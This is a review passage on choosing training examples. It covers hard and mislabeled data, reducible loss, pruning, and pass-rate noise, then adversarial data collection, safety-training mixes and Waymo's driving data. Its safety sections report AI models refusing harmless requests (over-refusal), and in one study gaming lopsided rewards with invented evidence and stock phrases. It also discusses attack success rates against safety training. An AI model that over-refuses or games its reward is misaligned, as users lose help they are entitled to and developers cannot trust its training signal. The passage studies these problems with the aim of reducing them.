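Training on the ambiguous third gave the best results of any subset, and beat training on the full dataset on the separate test. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17%, the model did no better than chance, although it could learn from a random 17%. When they replaced a tenth of those ambiguous examples with easy ones, the model learned successfully. Hard examples may therefore be the most informative, but the model also needs some easy ones to start learning.

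"Dataset Cartography" flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained the model to see where mislabeled examples fall on the map. Most of the flipped examples moved to the low-confidence region. A simple classifier, trained to recognize flipped examples by the model's confidence on them, then flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in the original WinoGrande data as mislabeled, and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

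Two of the researchers relabeled samples by hand without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged examples in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged examples.

These figures help explain why training on the hardest third still worked. Even if all 15,000 flagged SNLI examples were in the hardest third, they would make up only about 9% of it. The hardest 3%, however, could consist almost entirely of flagged examples. The size of the selected subset therefore matters as much as the number of wrong labels.

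### Reducible loss

If a second model, trained on other data, also has a high loss on an example, the label may be wrong or the answer unpredictable. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use this to choose examples:

1. Train a small model on held-out data.
2. Record its loss on every training example.
3. At each training step, draw a large random batch and compute the main model's loss on it.
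4. Subtract the small model's loss from the main model's, and train on the tenth of the batch with the largest difference.

The difference is called the reducible loss. The next table uses made-up numbers to show what the subtraction does.

| Example | Main model's loss | Small model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Learnable, not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
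| Learnable, but of a kind missing from the held-out data | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Choosing by reducible loss selects the learnable example, whereas the main model's loss would select the mislabeled one. Mindermann and colleagues compared both rules with uniform sampling. CINIC-10 is similar to CIFAR-10 but larger, and Clothing-1M contains a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled. The table gives final test accuracy.

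| Dataset | Highest loss | Uniform sampling | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 36% | 80% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, 10% wrong labels | 16% | 78% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 72% |

Selecting the training examples with the highest losses worked very badly when 10% of the labels were wrong. It also did badly on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 without added noise, so wrong labels can't be the only problem. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that outliers also contribute, because they have high losses but seldom resemble anything in the test data.

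The results also support the earlier distinction between drawing hard examples more often and changing the objective. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, choosing the examples with the largest gradients gave 23% accuracy. A method that drew such examples more often but reduced their weights to compensate reached 84%, close to uniform sampling. The second method also drew examples at random instead of always taking those with the largest gradients, which may explain part of the difference.

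On Clothing-1M, choosing examples by reducible loss matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling in about an eighteenth of the training steps, averaged over several networks. Total computation fell by a smaller factor, 2.7 for one network, because the method evaluates ten images for every one it trains on. The method worked even though the small model was only 62% accurate. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning.

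However, reducible loss is a poor guide for a developer who cares about rare cases. A kind of example that is missing from the held-out data looks unlearnable, as the last row of the made-up example shows. Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the classes supplied 80% of the images. Choosing by loss selected more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did, while choosing by reducible loss selected somewhat fewer. They suggest training the small model on held-out data that properly represents all groups, but did not test this.

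### Keeping only the hard examples

Data pruning deletes part of a dataset before training. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied which examples to keep, using a linear classifier trained on labels from another linear classifier. In this setup, the hard examples are those closest to the boundary between the classes, and all the labels are correct.

Keeping only the hard examples gives a lower error than keeping a random subset of the same size, provided there are many examples per parameter. With few examples per parameter, it does worse than random, and keeping the easy examples is better. This is because hard examples show the exact position of the boundary between classes, which doesn't help a model that hasn't yet learned from easy examples roughly where the boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a network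 on subsets of CIFAR-10.

In this theory, the error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples when they are chosen at random, but falls at least exponentially when they are well-chosen hard examples, provided that the trainer keeps a smaller fraction of the original dataset as that dataset grows.

This requires an almost perfect measure of difficulty. In practice, the trainer has to estimate the boundary with a preliminary model. If that model's boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

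The gains on ImageNet were much smaller. Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing measures of difficulty, and only a few matched training on the full dataset with noticeably less data, about 80% of the images. Every measure also worsened the imbalance between classes, which lowered accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced them. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, where the largest gains were expected.

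Pretraining seems to make up for scarce data. A pretrained network fine-tuned on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 did at least as well as one fine-tuned on all of it. But pruning removes the other examples completely, so oversampling hard examples while keeping the easy ones should carry less risk of failing to learn the rough boundary between classes.

### How reliable are pass rates?

Language-model developers often estimate a prompt's difficulty from 8 or 16 sampled answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliable these estimates are. It counts a prompt as hard if its pass rate is at most 10%.

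With eight answers, a prompt makes the list only if all eight are wrong. A prompt with a true pass rate of 5% has a 34% chance of getting at least one correct answer and being wrongly left off. A prompt with a true pass rate of 20% has a 17% chance of being wrongly included. With 128 answers, both errors are very unlikely.

Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two lists as the number of prompts on both divided by the number on at least one. They used 1,023 math problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They estimated the distribution of pass rates from 128 answers to each problem and used it to predict the agreement between two independent lists.

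| Answers per prompt | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | – |
| 16 | 0.73 | – |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | – |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | – |

An agreement of 0.63 means that two lists of equal length share about 77% of their prompts. Chakma and colleagues fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 answers before collecting the data, and both measurements were slightly higher than predicted but within the predicted range. The numbers depend on how many prompts are close to the threshold, so another model or dataset could need far fewer answers or far more.

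Pikus and colleagues chose the hardest tenth of their problems using only five attempts per problem, so a second round of attempts would probably have produced a somewhat different tenth. Training on it still helped, which suggests a rough list can be good enough for training. Such a list is much less suitable for deciding that a particular prompt is beyond the model.

### Are some prompts unlearnable?

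Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied math problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still had a pass rate below 10% afterwards. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the problems that met this definition in every run.

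| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable | Never solved in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17% | 14% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of the initially hard problems. They don't add up to 100%, because some problems fell into different categories in different runs.

If these prompts really can't be learned, oversampling them is a waste. Chen and colleagues tried several remedies on the smallest model. They sampled four times as many answers and put exactly one correct answer in each group of eight, reusing earlier ones if necessary. They also trained on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 answers each, and loosened the limits on how far an update could change the model. None of this closed the gap. When they added easier subproblems written by GPT-5, the model learned the subproblems but made little progress on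 the originals.

They attribute the failure to how the model internally represents these problems. A correct answer to an unlearnable problem changed the parameters in a different direction from correct answers to other problems, so practice on one problem did little to improve performance on another. The model also often reached the correct answers through wrong reasoning, by a shortcut or a lucky error.

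Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smallest model, with five training runs and some changed settings, including a lower limit on answer length. Average reward on the supposedly unlearnable prompts did rise, but only by 0.04 per 100 updates, compared with 0.11 for the learnable prompts and 0.38 for the easy ones.

The list of unlearnable prompts was much less stable than this difference in speed. Chakma and colleagues started from 292 prompts with a measured pass rate of at most 10%, and each training run put between 145 and 150 of them on the list. Chen and colleagues' rule, which drops a prompt if it went unsolved throughout any one run, left 74 prompts after five runs. Dropping only the prompts that went unsolved in all five runs left 228.

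More runs don't make the list more accurate. The rule drops any prompt that goes unsolved throughout a run, but it also requires a low pass rate in every run, which favors the prompts most likely to go unsolved. With enough runs, almost nothing would remain. A prompt that is never solved in training isn't necessarily impossible. Of the 218 prompts dropped for this reason, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts at each.

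Most of the disagreement between runs about which tasks are hard came from random variation in the sampled answers. Two sets of 32 answers from the same trained model produced lists of hard tasks with an agreement of 0.80, barely higher than the 0.75 for separately trained models. Pooling the answers works better than requiring several small samples to agree. A single estimate from 128 answers gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting 128 answers into four blocks of 32 and requiring a low pass rate in each gave 0.79.

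The evidence about representations weakened but did not disappear. Chakma and colleagues found that updates from different prompts were 2.3 times as similar among easy prompts as among unlearnable ones. But they averaged each prompt's update over its correct answers, typically 8 for unlearnable prompts and 65 for easy ones. An average over fewer answers is noisier, which makes updates look less alike. With 11 correct answers for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had that many, and these were probably the easier ones.

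A shortage of mixed groups doesn't fully explain the slow learning. Unlearnable prompts contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable ones. But 22% of the unlearnable prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. Bad reasoning behind the correct answers remains a possible cause, but Chakma and colleagues couldn't check because they hadn't stored the answers from training.

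They also tested whether the choice of list matters for training. Removing the prompts on one list cut the usable training signal by 5%, and removing those on another cut it by 28%. The resulting models differed by less than one point in test accuracy, which is too small a difference for the experiment to measure reliably.

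## Adversarial data and safety training for language models

Adversarial training for image classifiers relies on an algorithm that changes each image too slightly to alter its correct label. Text is harder to alter this way, because changing one word can change the correct answer. Researchers therefore often pay people to write examples that fool a model.

### Questions written to fool a model

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 741 paid writers. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions whose answers appeared in the text. Some writers saw a model's answers as they worked and earned a bonus for every question it got wrong, while others wrote ordinary questions without a model.

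The researchers then built equal-sized training sets of about 11,300 questions, with the same number of questions about each passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The last row is an average calculated from their results on 12 datasets from other sources.

| Test questions | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from writers trying to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
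|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 48.0% | 42.9% |
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| 12 other datasets | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions, including those aimed at a different model, but reduced it on ordinary questions and most unfamiliar datasets. Most of the decline came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Compared with training on a random selection of the same writers' questions, this filtering raised scores on adversarial questions by about a point and lowered them by 4.6 points on both ordinary questions and the unfamiliar datasets.

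The bonus changed what people asked about. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of those that fooled BERT did, probably because BERT was good at finding dates. Questions that required working with numbers became more common. This helped on DROP, a dataset that tests such reasoning, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 24.4% when trained on ordinary questions to 34.1% when trained on questions that had fooled BERT. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some may also have fooled the model because their reference answers were wrong.

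A developer would normally add adversarial questions to existing data instead of training on them alone. Trained on 23,100 existing questions alone, RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets. Adding the ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7%, and adding the random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0%. Adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2%.

### Twenty rounds of adversarial writing

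Kaushik and colleagues' writers always faced the same model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) instead retrained the model after every round, so writers had to keep finding new weaknesses. The model's task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. To make many rounds feasible, the researchers used only ten paragraphs and collected 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds. A second group of writers wrote sentences against a fixed model, and a third wrote them without a model.

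At least three other people checked each label, and the researchers discarded sentences if the checkers disagreed too much. For the test set, researchers who were not trying to fool a model wrote about 980 sentences on the same ten paragraphs.

Training on ordinary sentences gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but the benefit soon leveled off. By round 20, the model trained on sentences from the updated contest reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter's accuracy was about 79%. Training on sentences written against the fixed model gave accuracy between the two. People scored 93.2%.

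The adversarial sentences were longer and more varied, and fewer of their answers could be guessed from superficial clues such as shared words. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of such sentences is hard to learn from, while a large one covers more of the task. In data pruning, too, hard examples helped only when there were enough of them. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much to collect as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run.

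The gain did not extend to unfamiliar text. On two other datasets for the same task, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model had before any of this training. Both experiments therefore give little support to the idea that training on adversarially written examples makes models read more reliably in general. Wallace and colleagues do show that it can improve accuracy on ordinary sentences about familiar material if the developer runs many rounds.

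### A filter for rare failures

Average accuracy matters less when a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied this problem using a harmless task as a stand-in. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. After each rejection, the language model generated another continuation.

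They first trained the classifier on labeled story excerpts, drawing those with injuries up to five times as often. An early test suggested that this oversampling helped, but the effect was not statistically significant. They then added three kinds of adversarial examples:

1. Contractors wrote injurious continuations that the classifier accepted.
2. A language model paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
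3. Contractors wrote more examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

Every version of the classifier trained on the same total number of excerpts. The table compares the original classifier with the one trained on all three kinds.

| Measure | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
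| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in randomly sampled text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| How often people preferred filtered to unfiltered text (50% means equal quality) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Adversarial training made failures harder to find but did not measurably change how often they occurred in ordinary text. The original classifier missed so few injuries that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. With two misses, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

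The remaining failures seemed less severe, with injuries more often implied than stated. But this partly reflects what the contractors looked for, because the researchers could still find direct injuries. The examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones almost as well, so the extra training had apparently left old weaknesses in place without creating many new ones.

Much of the classifier's reliability came from its strict threshold. It rejected any continuation to which it gave a 0.2% or higher probability of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers hardly noticed, because the language model could write another continuation. An assistant that rejected a quarter of its users' harmless requests could not compensate this way, because it cannot replace a user's request with a different one.

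### Refusal by surface resemblance

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. An example in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) is "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that contains a violent word. *OR-Bench* (2024), a widely used test, counts a response as over-refusal if the model declines when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One example is a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

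A training mix rich in harmful prompts can make a model overestimate the chance that a prompt is harmful. Suppose 80 of every 10,000 prompts in actual use contain the word "kill", and 20 of those 80 are harmful. A model that relied on this word alone would estimate a 25% chance that such a prompt is harmful. If the developer makes harmful prompts 20 times as common in training, there are 400 harmful prompts with the word for every 60 harmless ones, and the model's estimate rises to 87%.

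If nearly every training prompt with a violent word ends in a refusal, a model can easily fit the data by looking for such words, without understanding the whole prompt. The harmless prompts with violent words are then like the waterbirds on land in the classifier experiments, a small group that contradicts the misleading pattern. *XSTest* (2023), an early test of over-refusal, also attributes the problem to models being too sensitive to certain words and phrases.

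### Changing the share of safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to a training set of 20,000 general instructions. Most of the safety examples paired a harmful instruction with a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them (2% to 5% of the total) made a 7-billion-parameter model substantially safer. With 2,000 (9%), the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

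The usual benchmarks did not show this. On a test of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. A developer who checked only general ability would have concluded that the extra safety data had no downside.

More recent experiments also find a trade-off, though the best share of safety examples depends on the data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. As the number of general examples increased, the model kept more of its abilities but gained less in safety. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) varied the number of safety examples and examples meant to prevent over-refusal, and found a good balance with 1,200 of each.

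More safety data does not always make a model safer. Training on grade-school math can weaken a model's existing safety training, so *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into the math data. A small amount of safety data from one source greatly reduced the success rate of harmful requests, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because the examples covered only a few kinds of risk. With another, noisier source, safety got worse as the share of safety data increased. The safer models generally also refused more harmless prompts.

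*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to oversampling the hardest tasks. It fine-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters only on adversarial prompts, using the model itself to select difficult ones. The ranges in the table cover different versions of the training and, for the look-alikes, two test sets.

| Measure | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 3B model, before | 3B model, after |
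|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attacks on one benchmark | 11.5% | 2.1–3.1% | 20.1% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts that look like attacks | 20–22% | 74–84% | 14–22% | 90–94% |
| Refusal of plain harmless prompts | 4.5% | 32–36% | 5.1% | 44–55% |

On the larger model, a control run with the same amount of computation raised refusal of the look-alikes by at most a sixth as much, so the adversarial prompts caused the increase.

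Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks like those in the benchmark and the rest are plain and harmless. The 8B model would then give about nine fewer harmful answers and refuse roughly 2,900 more harmless requests. The harm from those nine answers might still outweigh the inconvenience, but a developer would want to look for a way to prevent it with fewer needless refusals.

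### Comparing models

Models still differ widely in over-refusal, the rate at which they refuse harmless prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on *OR-Bench* and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Several models almost never complied with harmful requests. Over-refusal and harmful compliance were nearly uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so models that refused more harmless prompts did not tend to refuse more harmful ones.

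This is consistent with the experiments in which more safety training increased both kinds of refusal. Models differ in ability and in the quality of their training data, and a better model can do well on both measures. Changing the share of safety data in a single model's training trades one measure off against the other. With only 21 models, the comparison also can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

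Over-refusal is also common in newer models that take audio input. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. All the models tested refused less often when they also received a written description of the background, so many of the refusals were probably due to missing context, which more training on harmful requests would not supply.

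Refusal rates are also a poor measure of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) judged the same answers for harmfulness and refusal. Models complied more often than they produced harmful answers, since an answer can be safe without being a refusal. While one small model was being trained, its harmful answers became less common even though its compliance increased overall. A developer tracking only refusals would have thought the model was becoming less safe.

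### Adding harmless look-alikes

If a misleading pattern in the training data causes over-refusal, the natural remedy is to add examples that break the pattern. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their model became too cautious partly because its training data had too few harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested a targeted version of this remedy. It extracted the features of harmful training prompts that seemed to trigger refusals, and generated harmless prompts with the same features. In one comparison on a Llama 2 model, safety training alongside general-purpose harmless data sharply increased refusal of harmless requests. Using the matched prompts instead kept such refusals much lower and still made the model safer. The effect of the harmless data therefore depended on its resemblance to the harmful data as well as its amount.

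*FalseReject* (2025) also provides harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones for training, and mixes safety data with nine times as much general data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests whether a model has learned the distinction using pairs of prompts about the same subject, one it should answer and one it should refuse. This is a stricter test than using harmless prompts on unrelated subjects, because the subject alone doesn't reveal the right response.

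The form of the refusals also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is harmful, and on both together. Models trained only on the explanations refused the fewest harmless prompts, with either 256 or 2,048 safety examples. An explanation has to refer to the particular request, but a fixed phrase such as "I can't help with that" fits every harmful prompt, so a model can learn to produce it without learning what makes a particular request harmful.

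### Rewards that favor refusal

Uneven rewards can bias a model toward refusing even when its training prompts are balanced. Suppose a model earns 1 point for refusing a harmful prompt, loses 0.2 for refusing a harmless one, and gets nothing for answering either. If a prompt is harmful with probability p, refusing has the higher expected reward when p > 0.2 × (1 − p), or p > 1/6. With a penalty of 1, the threshold would be 1/2. Raising the reward for correct refusals fivefold has the same effect on the threshold as making harmful prompts five times as common relative to harmless ones.

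*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested lopsided rewards on models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favored refusal. Another also depended on how the response compared with a reference answer.

The researchers used a much larger model to judge how often the trained models had exploited the reward instead of doing the task. With the lopsided reward, the smallest model did so in 42.6% of its responses on clear-cut data and 48.1% on ambiguous data. These figures include invented visual evidence and stock phrases as well as over-refusal, so the rate of over-refusal alone must be lower. Refusals also became more common on ambiguous data.

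Comparing responses with reference answers reduced the rate of reward exploitation on clear-cut data from 42.6% to 25.5%. Larger models also exploited the rewards less. At 32 billion parameters, the rates were 18.3% with the lopsided reward and 11.9% with the better one. Even at that size, more than half of the responses were worse after training with the lopsided reward than before. Yao and colleagues conclude that adding ambiguous examples without improving the reward makes the problem worse. Extra training on borderline prompts can therefore do harm if the reward is wrong on those prompts.

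A direct remedy for over-refusal is to reward helpfulness as well as refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores responses to harmless prompts by averaging a rating for general helpfulness and a rating for not refusing.

### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI went further in 2025, training GPT-5 with a method that doesn't limit the model to either answering or refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that training on refusals makes a model's response depend on the user's apparent intent rather than on whether the answer would be dangerous. In their example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one request but flatly refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms.

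The new method still begins by training the model to imitate good responses. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give only general information when details would be dangerous, and to decline politely and suggest alternatives when it can't help safely at all. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

helpfulness × safety,

where each score is between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful explanations and alternatives, not only doing what the user asked. The table uses made-up scores for a request that has both legitimate and dangerous uses.

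| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General information without dangerous details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the request were harmless, a full answer would score 1 and a bare refusal would still score only 0.1, so the reward discourages over-refusal without a separate penalty.

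Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with the new method and one with refusals. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and kept it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts may come from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with safety information 2. The average also leaves out unsafe answers, so the two models' scores cover somewhat different sets of responses. The small gain on harmless prompts is more relevant to over-refusal.

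Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's rules gave similar verdicts on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The "more helpful" columns show how often they preferred each model, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, new method | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two otherwise identical models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
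| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is less informative about the method, because those models also differ in design, data and general ability.

The new models' failures were also usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Counting failures alone would not show this improvement. Other developers and researchers have also moved from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026).

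### Attacks not seen in training

Safety training often also works against attacks that resemble those in the training data. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, each round of adversarial examples made the classifier better at catching examples aimed at earlier versions of it.

Safety training is less effective when the form of the input changes. Bianchi and colleagues trained one set of models to refuse harmful questions and another to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks and expected experts to find ways around the safety training.

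A fall in the success rate of new attacks also doesn't prove that a model has learned to recognize them. After the training in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the 8B model refused at least 74% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Such a model would block many unfamiliar attacks by refusing most prompts that look suspicious. To check whether a model can recognize new attacks, a developer has to test it on both new attacks and new harmless prompts of the same form, and see whether refusals rise only for the attacks.

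Safe completions may in principle generalize better, because the reward depends on the answer, and a dangerous answer is equally dangerous however the user phrased the request. The improvement on prompts with unclear intent fits this explanation. But Yuan and colleagues' main tests used a sample of real user prompts, so they don't show how well the method works against people who keep searching for weaknesses in the finished model.

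## Reports from large training projects

Teams at Waymo and Google DeepMind have emphasized hard cases in large training projects. The clearest evidence comes from smaller comparisons they ran alongside their main systems.

### Difficult driving at Waymo

Most of Waymo's recordings are uneventful. In about half of a random sample that Bronstein and colleagues looked at, nobody else on the road was moving. They predicted the difficulty of ten-second segments before training their driving agent:

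1. Take recordings on which Waymo had already tested several experimental planners (programs that decide how the car moves) in simulation.
2. Label a segment 1 if the planner caused a collision or near-miss, and 0 otherwise.
3. Turn overhead images of the car's path, the road and the other traffic into a short list of numbers.
4. Train a network to predict the label from these numbers, using 5,600 segments labeled 1 and 80,000 labeled 0.
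5. Use the network to score over five million newer segments, and sort them into ten equal groups by score.

The scores measure how difficult segments are for other planners, not for the agent in training, but that agent also collided more often on higher-scoring segments. Scoring a segment also takes much less computation than simulating the agent on it.

The agent learned mainly by imitating the recorded driving. The table shows how several versions did on 20,000 ordinary segments, averaged over ten training runs. Progress is the distance the agent covered along the route, divided by the distance the recorded car covered.

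| Training data | Collisions | Left the route | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Even spread of scores | 1.17% | 1.35% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift toward hard segments | 1.25% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
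| Hardest hundredth | 1.39% | 1.53% | 3.66% | 79.4% |

The even spread took about 57% of its draws from the hardest group. The gradual shift started with equal shares and ended with about 35% from the hardest group. This shift produced the 15% drop in collisions mentioned at the start of the report. A random tenth of the data did as well as all of it, so the saving in data didn't depend on choosing difficult segments.

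The hardest-tenth and even-spread agents had the fewest collisions on the hardest segments. On easy segments, they did no better than the random-tenth agent and sometimes did worse, especially at staying on the route and the road. The gradual shift helped less on the hardest segments but kept good performance on easy ones. Training on the hardest and easiest tenths together worked about as well, with a failure rate of 2.94%, but used twice as much data.

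Another experiment separated the effect of drawing hard segments more often from the effect of changing the objective. Bronstein and colleagues drew at least 75% of segments from the hardest group for most of training. The collision rate was 1.06% without correction. When they reduced the weights of those segments to restore the average loss as the objective, the rate was 1.99%, worse than with a random tenth of the segments. The benefit therefore seems to come from the changed objective. The correction also gives large weights to the few easy segments in each batch, and the resulting noise may explain why it did worse than random sampling. They tried about 20 variants, so the lowest collision rate is probably partly due to luck.

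A collision in 1.46% of ten-second segments is about one every 11 minutes, far too many for driving on real roads. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the agent. In a further test in busier traffic, some of the other vehicles could react. The even-spread agent again collided less often than the random-tenth agent, in 1.16% of segments compared with 1.47%, but it made less progress, 75.5% compared with 84.6%. Bronstein and colleagues don't explain the difference. An agent that had learned to expect trouble might drive this way, but they didn't test for that.

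Changing how the agent learns can also improve its performance on hard cases. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) added reinforcement learning to imitation learning, using over 100,000 miles of urban driving, and reduced failures in the most challenging situations by more than 38%.

### Newer driving projects

Waymo still searches for hard cases. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), its researchers used rules and a multimodal language model to search recordings of millions of miles of driving for rare situations, such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic" that looks for problems in driving logs and provides training signals.

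Waymo also creates new cases with its World Model, which is built on DeepMind's Genie 3 and can simulate situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded (Waymo, 2026). Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses these simulations to train on unusual scenarios. In a later post, Waymo (2026) explains that replaying recorded data isn't enough to test and improve driving in rare situations.

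These accounts show that Waymo considers hard cases worth the effort, but not how much they contribute.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) fine-tuned an existing driving planner on its original data, with and without a share of 1,121 generated dangerous scenarios. It measured ordinary driving on 559 of the unedited recorded scenes from which its dangerous tests were built. Adding the dangerous scenarios reduced progress on these scenes by only about one percentage point and hardly changed how often the planner braked hard.

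Training too long on a small set can still hurt performance. *CriticalScenes* (2026) fine-tuned the SparseDrive planner on 100 dangerous scenarios. The planner's performance in simulation peaked after two passes through the data and then got worse, so the researchers kept the version from the second pass. *OpenLongTail* (2026) includes 10,000 randomly chosen driving trajectories among its sources of extra training data, which helps separate the value of rare events from the value of more data.

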